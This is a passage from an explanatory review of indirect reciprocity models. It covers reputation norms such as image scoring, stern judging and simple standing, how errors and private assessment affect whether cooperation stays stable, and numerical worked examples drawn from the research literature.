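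In their formulas, discriminators make up a share c/(b(1 − e)s) of the stable mixture, where s is the average chance of knowing a recipient's reputation, measured one round earlier in each player's life. For example, suppose players live for 20 rounds and this chance rises in equal steps from 2.5% in the first round to 97.5% in the last. With b = 5, c = 1 and e = 5%, s is about 45%, and discriminators make up 47% of the mixture. ALLD players earn about 0.05 less per round than the others, so the mixture resists them. But this margin is much smaller than in Fishman's model, so a fairly small shock could still let defectors in.

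The same effect appears if discriminators refuse strangers and people's social circles shrink with age, because discriminators then refuse more often later in life. Brandt and Sigmund observe that both versions imply people should become less generous as they get older.

### Judging more than one act

Berger and Grüne attribute the problem to donors looking at only one of the recipient's past acts. In their model, donors see a random sample of n past acts and help unless the sample contains more than a certain number of refusals. They prove that when n is at least 2, discriminators can resist all other strategies of this type, including ALLC and ALLD, even though intended help sometimes fails. This is impossible when n = 1.

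Suppose that donors see two acts and tolerate one refusal, and that 5% of intended help fails. An ALLC player, who always tries to help, succeeds 95% of the time. A discriminator helps 94.7% of the time, so it receives almost as much help as the ALLC player. A stricter player who tolerates no refusals helps only 85% of the time, so donors more often see it refuse twice and deny it help. Because it gives less help but also receives less, whether it earns more than the tolerant discriminators depends on b/c. By Berger and Grüne's formulas, the tolerant discriminators resist every rival of this type if b/c is between about 5.3 and 10.3. Below this range, stricter players earn more, and above it ALLC does. The running example, with a ratio of 5, falls just below the range.

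Under ordinary image scoring, each additional act of help brings a player the same benefit. Tolerance helps by making this relationship nonlinear. A donor who tolerates one refusal strongly penalizes players who refuse often but hardly penalizes those who refuse rarely, so the best rate of helping can lie somewhere between always and never.

This stability depends on which rivals the model allows. Berger and Grüne cite Heller and Mohlin, who showed that if players can use any strategy and see only past acts, universal defection is the only stable outcome. A player's payoff depends only on how often it helps, so a mutant can ignore reputations and help at random at the best possible rate. This mutant would do better than the tolerant discriminators, and once it had spread, nobody would be left to refuse defectors. Berger and Grüne exclude such mutants by assuming that players don't randomize.

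### Groups of three

Suzuki and Akiyama instead modelled groups of three players, in which each player decides whether to pay c to give b/2 to each of the other two. A discriminator helps only if both of the others have good reputations. An ALLC player who enters a population of discriminators usually meets two of them, and if either has a bad reputation, the other refuses to help. The ALLC player then misses out on that help despite its own good reputation, so it no longer has a reliable advantage.

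In a model with a 1% rate of implementation errors and a 95% chance of another round, ALLD always wins if the cost is more than about 80% of the benefit. Between 40% and 80%, either ALLD or discriminators take over, depending on the starting mix. Between 5% and 40%, which includes the running example's 20%, a third outcome is possible, in which discriminators and ALLC players coexist.

Only the mixture of discriminators and ALLC players produces much cooperation. When discriminators take over, their reputations decay as in the two-player game and they stop helping, so the population is stable but no better off than one of defectors. In the mixture, ALLC players maintain the good reputations that discriminators require before helping, and discriminators keep defectors out. Suzuki and Akiyama call this a "nucleus shield". If a shock reduces the number of discriminators, ALLD grows for a while,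 but the discriminators drive it out, which doesn't reliably happen in the two-player game.

### Generous scoring

Observers can also keep judging single acts between two players if they sometimes forgive a refusal. Under generous scoring, somebody who helps gets a good reputation, and somebody who refuses gets one with probability

1 − c/((1 − 2μ)b).

With b = 5, c = 1 and μ = 5%, this is 78%. Observers forgive at random, regardless of the recipient's reputation.

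Glynatsi and colleagues explain the formula through the value of a good reputation. In a population of discriminators who use a first- or second-order rule, a good reputation is worth exactly b more than a bad one, because a reputation lasts until the player's next turn as donor, and the player is a recipient once on average before then. Under image scoring with 5% errors, helping instead of refusing raises the chance of a good reputation by 90 percentage points, which is worth 4.5, far more than the cost of helping. Under generous scoring, it raises the chance by only 20 points, from 75% to 95%, which is worth 1, exactly the cost of helping.

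Every player therefore earns the same. An ALLC player gets 4.75 and pays 1, so it earns 3.75. An ALLD player gets 3.75 and pays nothing. Discriminators, 93.75% of whom have good reputations, also earn 3.75 on average. Glynatsi and colleagues call norms with this property equalizers. In a numerical test with b = 1, c = 0.1 and a 1% rate of assessment errors, they found that ALLC, ALLD and even a player who helps only bad recipients earned the same payoff.

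Equalizers don't necessarily produce much cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues give a second-order example in which helping a good recipient always earns a good reputation and refusing to help a bad one never does. With the numbers from the running example, observers assign a good reputation after 78% of refusals to help good recipients and after 22% of acts of help towards bad ones. Every mutant again earns the same payoff as the discriminators, but that payoff is only 2 because half the population ends up with a bad reputation.

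Generous scoring is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can gain by switching, but it is not an ESS, since mutants can still spread by neutral drift. With 10% ALLD players in the population, only 90% of donors look at reputations, so the extra reputation from helping is worth 0.9 instead of 1 and no longer covers the cost of helping. The ALLD players earn 3.38 and the discriminators 3.28, so ALLD can now spread by selection rather than drift. ALLC players who drift in have a similar effect, since they also ignore reputations and make helping less rewarding.

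Observers can't solve this by adjusting how often they forgive refusals. If they forgive more than 78% of refusals, ALLD invades at once. If they forgive less, players again do better by helping, and ALLC spreads until the share of discriminators is so low that defectors do as well as everyone else.

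## Public reputations: how much error cooperation can bear

Under image scoring, either ALLC or ALLD can always spread, and generous scoring only makes everyone earn the same. Simple standing does better, because its discriminators earn more than both kinds of unconditional player. To find every norm with this property, Ohtsuki and Iwasa's *How should we define goodness?* (2004) tested all 4,096 combinations of an action rule with a third-order assessment rule, assuming public reputations. Only eight combinations, now known as the leading eight, were evolutionarily stable and produced a high level of cooperation even though donors sometimes failed to give intended help and observers sometimes reported the wrong thing.

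### What the leading eight share

Under all eight norms, a good donor helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and stays good either way. A good donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient, but stays bad after refusing one. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, describe successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving.

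These principles settle five of the eight cases that an observer can meet. In each of the other three, the verdict can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. All three involve a bad recipient:

| Norm | A good donor helps a bad recipient | A bad donor helps a bad recipient | A bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad |
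| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good |
| L4 | good | bad | good |
| L5 | bad | good | good |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad |

The action rules differ only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. The donor helps under L1 and L2, where helping is the only way to become good, and refuses under the other six.

An ALLD player fails against all eight for the same reason. When errors are rare, almost everyone is good, so the ALLD player soon gets a bad reputation for refusing to help good recipients. Good donors then refuse to help it, and they keep their good reputations because observers accept these refusals. The ALLD player could recover only by helping somebody, which it never does, so it earns close to 0 while everyone else earns close to 4. The three open verdicts hardly affect this outcome because bad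 recipients are rare.

Approving of justified refusals matters more for the level of cooperation than for keeping defectors out. Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms* (2007), used the replicator equation to study mixtures of ALLC players, ALLD players and discriminators under each of the 16 second-order norms. Discriminators were stable only under simple standing, stern judging and shunning. Defectors eventually invaded under the other 13.

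Shunning doesn't belong to the leading eight because its discriminators lose their good reputation when they refuse a bad recipient. As under image scoring, a discriminator's new reputation matches the recipient's old one, so half the population ends up with a bad reputation. With 5% assessment errors, discriminators earn 2, ALLC players 1.5 and ALLD players 0.25. Neither ALLC nor ALLD players can invade, but discriminators help each other only half the time.

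### What a good reputation is worth

An exhaustive search shows which norms survive but doesn't directly explain why. Glynatsi and colleagues derived a test that applies to any third-order norm under public assessment, at any error rate, including norms under which observers judge partly at random. Since mutants differ only in their action rule, it is enough to compare the payoffs from helping and refusing in each situation a donor can face.

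The calculation begins with h, the share of players who have a good reputation in the long run. Let r be the probability that a donor who follows the norm ends up good, with two letters for the reputations of the donor and the recipient. For example, r_GB is this probability for a good donor who meets a bad recipient. The share of good players stops changing when

h = h² r_GG + h(1 − h)(r_GB + r_BG) + (1 − h)² r_BB.

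If observers sometimes make assessment errors, this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. Under simple standing and stern judging, observers should always approve of what a discriminator does, so in the running example all four probabilities are 95%, and so is h, the share of good players. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient should stay bad, so r_BB is only 5% and h is 94.8%.

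The next quantity is Δv, the amount by which a good player will earn more than a bad one from now on. It equals

Δv = (bA − cB)/(1 − S).

A is how much more often a good player receives help than a bad one, and B is how much more often a good player gives it. S, which measures how long reputations last, is the difference between a good player's and a bad player's chance of being good after their next turn as donor.

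Under a second-order norm, neither observers nor discriminators consider the donor's own reputation, so S and B are zero. Discriminators help only good recipients, so A is 1. This gives Δv = b, which is 5 in the running example, the same value used for generous scoring.

Third-order norms can make a good reputation worth more or less than this. Under L7, bad players sometimes stay bad after their next turn, which makes S about 0.05 and raises Δv to 5.25. Under L1 and L2, bad donors help everyone, so only the 95% of donors who are good treat good recipients better than bad ones, and A is 0.95. Good donors also avoid the cost of helping the 5% of recipients who are bad, so B is −0.05 and Δv = 4.75 + 0.05 = 4.8.

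Helping instead of refusing changes the donor's chance of getting a good reputation, and the donor's gain from helping is this change multiplied by Δv. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm is an ESS if and only if this gain is greater than the cost of helping, c, in every situation where the norm prescribes helping, and less than c in every situation where it prescribes refusing.

Under simple standing, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from 5% to 95%. This is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, more than the cost of 1, so donors should help. With a bad recipient, observers approve of both helping and refusing, so helping doesn't improve the donor's reputation and donors should refuse. Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient lowers the donor's chance from 95% to 5%, so the donor loses 4.5 in addition to the cost.

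Image scoring fails this test because donors also gain 4.5 by helping a bad recipient, whom discriminators are meant to refuse. Generous scoring fails because the gain is exactly 1 in every situation, so players have no reason to prefer either helping or refusing.

### The error threshold

Under simple standing and stern judging, donors never have a reason to help a bad recipient, so stability depends only on encounters with good recipients. If observers make only assessment errors, the condition for stability is (1 − 2μ)b > c.

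The other two errors add a factor each. Suppose, as Glynatsi and colleagues do, that ε counts only refusals that observers mistake for help. A donor who refuses a good recipient then ends up good with probability

(1 − ε)μ + ε(1 − μ).

A donor who intends to help succeeds with probability 1 − e and then ends up good with probability 1 − μ. If the attempt fails, observers treat it like any other refusal. Intending to help therefore raises the chance of a good reputation by

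(1 − e)(1 − ε)(1 − 2μ).

Implementation errors also reduce the value of a good reputation to (1 − e)b, because other donors' help sometimes fails. They reduce the expected cost of helping to (1 − e)c, so these two effects cancel. The norm is stable if

b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)).

The table gives the ratio of benefit to cost above which cooperation is stable under simple standing and stern judging.

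| Error rate | Assessment errors only | All three errors at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| 30% | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| 40% | 5.00 | 13.89 |

The running example has a ratio of 5, so the two norms withstand any assessment error rate below 40%. If all three errors are equally common, the norms withstand a rate of almost 30%. Glynatsi and colleagues checked the formula numerically for a much harder case, with b = 1 and c = 0.8. The norms were stable at the error rates where the formula predicts stability and unstable elsewhere.

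Assessment errors do more damage than the other two because they give some helpers a bad reputation and some refusers a good one, so μ is doubled. Implementation errors harm only helpers, and mistaking refusals for help benefits only refusers. If observers also mistook help for refusal at the same rate, the last factor would become 1 − 2ε. With all error rates at 5%, the threshold would rise from 1.23 to 1.30.

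*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) gives another interpretation of 1 − 2μ: assessment errors have the same effect as if observers judged correctly with that probability and otherwise tossed a coin. At μ = 50%, reputations are therefore random. The paper also shows that no norm of this second-order kind can do better with assessment errors alone. None is stable when (1 − 2μ)b is below c, and the highest payoff under a stable one is (1 − μ)(b − c), which is 3.8 in the running example. Cooperation may remain stable at higher error rates if donors can also punish others at a cost to themselves.

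The threshold assumes a very large population whose members interact so often that reputations reach their long-run values. With only a few rounds, cooperation needs a higher ratio, as in the error-free models.

### Why a little error helps

The payoffs that determine the threshold show that a small rate of public error can protect cooperation. In the running example, discriminators earn 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 under both norms.

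A lone ALLD player has a good reputation 9.5% of the time, because observers either mistakenly approve when it refuses a good recipient (0.95 × 0.05) or correctly approve when it refuses a bad one (0.05 × 0.95). It therefore earns 0.095 × 5 = 0.475.

Under simple standing, an ALLC player earns 3.75, because it also gives up payoff to help bad recipients. Under stern judging, helping them also hurts its reputation, so it has a good reputation only 90.5% of the time and earns 4.525 − 1 = 3.525.

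The following table repeats the calculation for other rates of assessment error.

| Assessment error rate | Discriminators | ALLC under simple standing | ALLC under stern judging | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 3.96 | 3.95 | 3.90 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.10 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 30% | 2.80 | 2.50 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
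| 40% | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

Without errors, ALLC players earn the same payoff of 4 as discriminators, so their share can drift upwards until ALLD can invade. Any public error removes this tie, because it gives some recipients a bad reputation, and discriminators refuse to help them while ALLC players still do. Under simple standing, more frequent errors put ALLC further behind the discriminators but bring ALLD's payoff closer to theirs. At an error rate of 40%, ALLD earns as much as the discriminators, and above that it invades directly.

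At low error rates, this protection reduces cooperation only slightly, but under simple standing it is weak. Discriminators earn only cμ more than an ALLC player, or 0.05 in the running example, so ALLC could still spread by chance in a small population. Under stern judging, ALLC players also lose reputation for helping players with bad reputations, which raises the difference to 0.275.

ALLC would also have to spread a long way before it let defectors in. Under either norm, discriminators earn more than ALLD players whenever they make up more than

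c/(b(1 − 2μ))

of the population, whatever mixture of ALLC and ALLD players makes up the rest. With 5% errors this is 22%. Starting from a population of discriminators, ALLC would therefore have to reach 78% against a steady disadvantage. Under image scoring, by contrast, ALLC players earn more than discriminators and reach the same 78% by selection.

The share of discriminators needed for cooperation rises with the error rate μ, from 20% without errors to 25% at μ = 10%, 33% at μ = 20% and 100% at μ = 40%. Errors therefore make it easier for the population to shift to defection well before they make the norm itself unstable. They also reduce everyone's payoff, because people with bad reputations receive less help.

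### Differences among the leading eight

Simple standing and stern judging have the same threshold and, with only assessment errors, leave an ALLD player with the same payoff. Stern judging, the harsher norm, reduces the payoffs of people who help bad recipients. Glynatsi and colleagues compared the residents with mutants using each of the 15 alternative action rules, with b = 1, c = 0.2 or 0.6, and all three error rates at 10%. On average, mutants lost more payoff by deviating from stern judging than from simple standing.

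Many earlier simulation studies found stern judging to be the most successful of the leading eight, even though its region of stability is no larger than that of simple standing and smaller than those of some other norms. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that its advantage comes from the size of the penalty, which makes invasion harder when chance affects which strategies spread.

Their formulas can also be applied to the other six norms. With 5% assessment errors and no others, the payoffs are:

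| Norm | Value of a good reputation (Δv) | Residents | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.80 | 3.81 | 3.76 | 0.50 |
| L2 | 4.80 | 3.81 | 3.57 | 0.50 |
| L3 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 3.75 | 0.48 |
| L4 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 3.74 | 0.48 |
| L5 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 3.55 | 0.48 |
| L6 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 3.53 | 0.48 |
| L7 | 5.25 | 3.79 | 3.74 | 0.26 |
| L8 | 5.25 | 3.79 | 3.51 | 0.26 |

Residents earn almost the same payoff under all eight norms, and ALLD earns much less than residents under every norm. ALLC's payoff is within about 0.06 of the residents' under L1, L3, L4 and L7, where a good donor can help a bad recipient without losing reputation. Under the other four, ALLC earns at least 0.24 less than the residents.

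Glynatsi and colleagues mapped the error rates at which each norm is stable and found the widest region for L7. L7 does better because it makes a good reputation more valuable. A bad player who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever they do, so losing a good reputation hurts for longer. With assessment errors alone, the minimum ratio b/c for L7 is 1.14 at an error rate of 10% and 1.43 at 20%, compared with 1.25 and 1.67 for both simple standing and stern judging. L8 does equally well unless observers also mistake refusals for help, because a good donor who rightly refuses a bad recipient can then lose reputation under L8 but not under L7.

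The tradeoff is slower recovery. At an error rate of 20%, 77% of players are good under L7, compared with 80% under simple standing.

### Forgiving quickly or deterring defectors

Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, found a broader conflict between recovering from mistakes and deterring defectors. They rederived the leading eight and showed that these norms are stable for any b greater than c when errors are rare. Sixteen further norms, which they call the secondary sixteen, are stable and fully cooperative if b is greater than 2c. No other deterministic norm that updates only the donor's reputation is both stable and fully cooperative, however large the benefit.

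Under the secondary sixteen, a bad donor earns a good reputation by refusing to help a good recipient. A bad player therefore loses b in missed help but saves c by not helping. This makes a good reputation worth only b − c, which must exceed the cost c of helping, so b > 2c.

The simplest of the sixteen, called Forgiver, gives a bad reputation only to a good donor who refuses a good recipient. The donor's next act, whatever it is, restores its good reputation. When errors are rare, an ALLD player under Forgiver alternates between good and bad and gets help half the time. It earns b/2 = 2.5, while residents earn 4. If b were below 2c, the ALLD player would earn more than residents. With 5% assessment errors, the ALLD player earns 2.43 and residents earn 3.61. Forgiver therefore still resists defectors in the running example, but by a much smaller margin than the leading eight.

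Forgiver doesn't recover from errors any better either, because a bad player neither receives nor gives help. Murase and Hilbe calculated that, when errors are rare, one assessment error leads on average to one refusal under the leading eight and two under the secondary sixteen. If a donor intends to help but fails, the total, including that failure, is two under the leading eight and three under the secondary sixteen.

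Communities can recover faster if observers also update the recipient's reputation. Suppose observers make a bad recipient good again when a good donor refuses to help it. Under the leading eight, this halves the number of refusals that follow from an assessment error. But it also restores every ALLD player's good reputation as soon as somebody refuses to help it. The ALLD player again gets help half the time, and the minimum ratio b/c rises from 1 to 2.

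In the running example, b/c is 5, so a community could be this lenient and still sustain cooperation. It couldn't if b were only slightly larger than c. Murase and Hilbe conclude that norms which correct errors quickly need a higher benefit to remain stable.

### Universal defection is always stable

Glynatsi and colleagues' test confirms that universal defection is stable under every assessment rule, including those of the leading eight, at any error rate. Nobody helps anyone in such a population, so Δv is zero and a player can't gain more by helping than they give up.

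As in the error-free models, discriminators can spread among defectors only if their share already exceeds a threshold, here 22%, or if chance raises it above that level.

A stable norm doesn't necessarily produce much cooperation. The stability test depends on how much helping changes a donor's chance of a good reputation, but not on how high that chance is. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that stable norms can therefore produce any level of cooperation. Shunning, for example, is stable with a payoff of 2. Ohtsuki and Iwasa avoided this problem by requiring both stability and a high level of cooperation.

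### Other games and larger groups

All these results concern the donation game. Peña and colleagues extended the search to every simultaneous two-player game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff but players may be tempted to defect. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and the stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other. Observers can take account of both players' reputations and actions, which allows 65,536 assessment rules. Combined with 16 action rules, these give 1,048,576 norms.

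Peña and colleagues assumed public assessment, with one observer judging both players after each interaction. In the main analysis, players who intend to cooperate fail to do so 2% of the time, and observers assign the wrong reputation 2% of the time. For each norm, they calculated how often residents cooperate. They then drew 1,000 sets of payoffs from each class of game and counted how often the norm resisted all 15 alternative action rules.

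A group of 1,024 norms was both highly cooperative and much more stable than the rest. Under all of them, good players should cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. They are also "consistent", meaning that as long as the partner follows the norm, observers approve of the action the rule prescribes and condemn the opposite. Simple standing is inconsistent because observers approve of helping a bad recipient, which discriminators refuse to do. Only two of the leading eight, L2 and L6, are consistent.

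The leading eight still do well in the settings earlier researchers tested. With no implementation errors and very rare assessment errors, all eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma in the study, including the donation game. Outside the prisoner's dilemma, ALLC players can invade L1, L3, L4 and L7 in some stag hunts. In the running example, ALLC also comes closest to the residents under these four norms. L5 and L8 resist ALLC, but other action rules can invade them.

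L6 fails only in some snowdrift games. When two bad players meet under L6, both defect. In these games, a mutant who cooperates can earn more, even though observers condemn it for cooperating with a bad partner. Under L2, bad players already cooperate with everyone, and observers approve. L2 is the only one of the leading eight that is stable in all three classes of game.

Peña and colleagues repeated the analysis at other small error rates and reached the same conclusions. Consistent norms with L2's action rule were the most stable at all but the highest rate of assessment error they tried. This supports the result for public reputations, but consistent norms can still perform badly when opinions are private and observers disagree, as stern judging does.

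Errors can also affect larger groups differently from pairs. In the two-player donation game, the share of good players settles at a single value for each error rate, so it changes smoothly as errors become more common. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies games with several players. Under the most successful norms, players should help if everyone in the group is good and stop if anyone is bad. As in pairs, lowering any type of error makes norms easier to stabilize. But failed help and wrong assessments can push the group past a tipping point at which good reputations collapse, and returning the error rate to its previous level may not be enough to restore them.

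## Private reputations: when defectors become hard to tell apart

Glynatsi and colleagues derived the thresholds for public reputations by assuming that everyone agrees on each person's reputation, even when it is mistaken. They call this assumption a strong idealization. When people form their own opinions, a donor can refuse to help someone for a good reason and still look like a defector to everyone who thinks well of the recipient.

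### One mistake, three disagreements

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki use three players, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, to show how an assessment error grows. All three begin with good opinions of each other and of themselves.

Ana helps Ben, but Cleo mistakenly records Ana as bad. Cleo is the next donor and meets Ana. As a discriminator, Cleo refuses to help and considers the refusal justified. Ana and Ben still think Ana is good, so they consider the refusal unjustified and judge Cleo bad.

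Now suppose Ben meets Cleo. Ben refuses, and Ana approves because she also thinks Cleo is bad. Cleo, who has a good opinion of herself, judges Ben bad. The image matrix, in which each row gives one player's opinions, now looks like this:

| Opinion held by | About Ana | About Ben | About Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | good | good | bad |
| Ben | good | good | bad |
| Cleo | bad | bad | good |

Four of the nine opinions are bad, although only one observer made a mistake and nobody has tried to exploit anyone. The players now disagree about the reputations of all three players.

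Up to this point, simple standing and stern judging lead to the same opinions. They differ if Ana now helps Ben, whom Cleo considers bad. Under simple standing, Cleo approves of helping a bad recipient, so she considers Ana good again. If Cleo and Ben then each help Ana, all nine opinions are good again.

Under stern judging, Cleo condemns Ana for helping a bad recipient. Ana and Ben keep helping each other and refusing Cleo, while Cleo refuses them both. Each of these acts confirms the opinions the three already hold, so only another mistake can end the split.

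### From the recipient's goodness to the donor's

Nobody can follow every opinion among thousands of players, so Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, calculated how many players have each level of goodness, the share of observers who think well of a player. They assumed that everyone uses the same second-order norm, observes every encounter and judges independently.

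Suppose a donor meets a recipient whose goodness is p. The donor is a random member of the population, so with probability p the donor considers the recipient good and therefore helps. A share p of the observers also considers the recipient good, and the rest consider the recipient bad. Each group judges the donor by the norm, but 5% of observers record the opposite verdict. In a large population, chance differences among observers average out, so p and the donor's act determine the donor's new goodness.

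Each norm therefore has two formulas, or maps, one for donors who help and one for donors who refuse. With 5% assessment errors, they are:

| Norm | Donor's new goodness after helping | Donor's new goodness after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Simple standing | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.9p |
| Stern judging | 0.05 + 0.9p | 0.95 − 0.9p |
| Shunning | 0.05 + 0.9p | 0.05 |

If 80% of observers think well of the recipient, 23% will think well of a donor who refuses to help, under either simple standing or stern judging. If the donor helps, 95% will think well of them under simple standing but only 77% under stern judging, because the observers who think badly of the recipient will also think badly of the donor.

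Applying the maps repeatedly gives the long-run distribution of goodness. Under simple standing, everyone who has just helped has a goodness of 0.95. A donor who refuses a recipient at 0.95 gets 0.095, one who refuses a recipient at 0.095 gets 0.86, and one who refuses a recipient at 0.86 gets 0.17. The chain continues, with fewer players at each further level. In the running example, 90.2% of players are at 0.95, 4.5% at 0.095 and 4.1% at 0.86, which leaves about 1% for all other levels.

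Simple standing produces a few very unpopular players even though it is the most lenient of the four norms. Most of these players refused to help someone whom almost nobody else considered bad. Their reputations recover the next time they help anyone.

In a finite population, chance spreads each level into a narrow bell curve. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that the calculated curves very closely matched simulations of 500 players in which donors acted against their intentions 10% of the time and observers misjudged 10% of the time.

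### Stern judging ends in coin tosses

Both of stern judging's maps leave a goodness of 0.5 unchanged and bring any other value 10% closer to it, so donors' goodness moves towards 0.5 whatever they do. The final result is the same with 5% errors as with 0.1% errors, and only the time it takes to get there differs.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, had already proved that the average must be one half. The argument is simplest if everyone observes every act. Let a be the probability that two random players agree about a third. Under stern judging, an observer who agrees with the donor about the recipient approves of whatever the donor does, and an observer who disagrees condemns it. With 5% errors, the share of good opinions after the next round is

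0.95a + 0.05(1 − a).

Now take two observers of the same donor. If they agree about the recipient, they reach the same verdict unless exactly one of them errs, which happens 9.5% of the time. If they disagree about the recipient, they reach opposite verdicts unless exactly one errs. The probability that they agree about the donor is therefore

0.905a + 0.095(1 − a).

Each round multiplies the gap between a and one half by 0.81. Players who begin in full agreement agree 90.5% of the time after one round and 56% after ten. In the long run, both a and the share of good opinions approach one half, so two observers agree about somebody no more often than they would by chance.

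Uchida and Sasaki's full proof also covers donors who sometimes fail to help and populations in which only some players see each act. If donors sometimes fail, missed observations are enough to cause the collapse even without assessment errors. In a simulation, they started 100 players with good opinions of each other, let 99% of players see each act and set the assessment error rate to 1%. After 50 encounters, most players still agreed about who was good. After 5,000 encounters, or 50 turns as donor per player, the image matrix had no visible pattern.

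Uchida and Sasaki attribute the collapse to the lack of any way to repair a disagreement. Two stern judges who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses.

Half the population then has a good opinion of an ALLD player, as of everyone else, so the ALLD player's payoff is b/2. Residents also receive b/2, but they help half the time, which lowers their payoff to (b − c)/2. ALLD therefore earns more at any positive error rate, whatever the values of b and c. The threshold for public reputations, under which stern judging withstands error rates of almost 40% when b/c is 5, doesn't apply here.

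The following table gives payoffs in the running example, calculated from the maps.

| Norm | Residents, public | Residents, private | ALLC, private | ALLD, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Simple standing | 3.80 | 3.61 | 3.75 | 0.69 |
| Stern judging | 3.80 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Shunning | 2.00 | 0.21 | −0.51 | 0.25 |

Image scorers and stern judges both hold good opinions half the time, yet ALLD does badly among image scorers and best of all among stern judges. Under image scoring, half the players have a goodness of 0.95 and half 0.05, depending on their last action. Under stern judging, everyone has a goodness of 0.5. A low average reputation reduces cooperation, but defectors gain the advantage only when reputations no longer depend on behaviour.

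Image scoring has the same payoffs under public and private assessment because its observers ignore the recipient's reputation when they judge a donor, so disagreements about that reputation have no effect. ALLC still invades image scoring under private assessment.

### Sixteen norms against each other

To see whether any norm can keep cooperation stable under these conditions, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested all 16 second-order norms. They placed a few players with one norm in a large population with another, calculated how each group saw itself and the other, and compared payoffs. A norm counted as an ESS only if none of the other 15 could invade it. The rivals included universal approvers, who intend to judge everyone good, and universal condemners, who intend to judge everyone bad. These act like ALLC and ALLD players, except that assessment errors occasionally lead an approver to refuse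 and a condemner to help. The analysis assumed that donors always did what they intended, because small rates of implementation error didn't change the pattern.

Four norms, including stern judging, are indistinguishable because they all give everybody a goodness of one half. Of the remaining norms, only simple standing, shunning and universal condemnation can be stable. Universal condemnation is stable at any error rate and any b/c, just as universal defection is under public assessment.

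Simple standing works because it still separates its own players from defectors. For small μ, a fraction of about 1 − 2μ of its players have a goodness near 1 − μ, while about 1 − 3μ of universal condemners have a goodness near 2μ. When errors are rare, public and private assessment give almost the same results. Cooperation is slightly lower under private assessment, at about 1 − 2μ instead of 1 − μ, because some discriminators refuse to help recipients whom most players consider good.

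Simple standing is stable only if b/c lies between a lower and an upper limit, which are 1.92 and 4.38 at an error rate of 10%. The table shows which rivals invade at that error rate, and when.

| Rival norm | Invades simple standing if b/c is |
|---|---|
| Universal approval | above 4.38 |
| Condemning only the refusal of bad recipients | above 6.35 |
| Image scoring | below 1.92 |
| Shunning | below 1.44 |
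| Universal condemnation | below 1.42 |
| Stern judging | below 1.31 |

As the benefit b falls, image scoring is the first norm that can invade, well before defectors can. Image scorers refuse anyone who refused last time, even if the refusal was justified, so they help less often than players who use simple standing. These extra refusals hurt their reputations somewhat, so they also receive less help, but if b is small, the help they lose is worth less than what they save by refusing. In the running example, image scorers would help 86% of the time and get help 87% of the time, against 90% for both among residents, so they would earn 3.50, less than the residents' 3.61.

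Helping is always safe for a donor's reputation under simple standing, but a discriminator who refuses to help someone they consider bad risks a bad reputation, because many observers may consider the recipient good. Universal approvers refuse less often than residents, so slightly more people think well of them. If the benefit of receiving help is large enough, this advantage outweighs the additional cost of helping.

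No such upper limit exists under public assessment. A refusal that the donor considers justified looks justified to everyone, and ALLC players gain no reputation by avoiding such refusals.

The range between the limits widens as errors become rarer. With 5% errors, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas give limits of about 1.4 and 6.4, so simple standing is stable in the running example. With 10% errors, it is not stable, because the example's value of 5 is above the upper limit of 4.38. Simulations with 10,000 players, 3% of them mutants, confirmed the calculated limits.

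This is the strongest argument so far that cooperation can survive when people err privately, but it requires that players interact for so long that their initial reputations no longer matter, and that everyone sees every act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki point out that in real societies only a limited number of people observe what anyone does.

Other models have reached less favorable conclusions. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han (2021) found many moral rules that were stable under private assessment when there were no errors, but none when errors occurred. Hilbe and colleagues, who simulated competition in small populations, also found that simple standing fails. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference between their result and that of Hilbe and colleagues to how success was measured. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested whether a rare mutant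 earns more in a very large population, while the simulations measured how often a mutant takes over through selection and chance.

### Why shunning is stable but barely cooperative

Under Shunning, observers condemn every refusal to help, and they also condemn help given to bad recipients. Once disagreements spread, a donor who helps looks good only to observers who consider the recipient good, and few do. With 5% errors, average goodness falls to 0.053, and players help each other about one time in twenty. Most of that help results from mistakes, when an observer wrongly judges someone good and then helps them.

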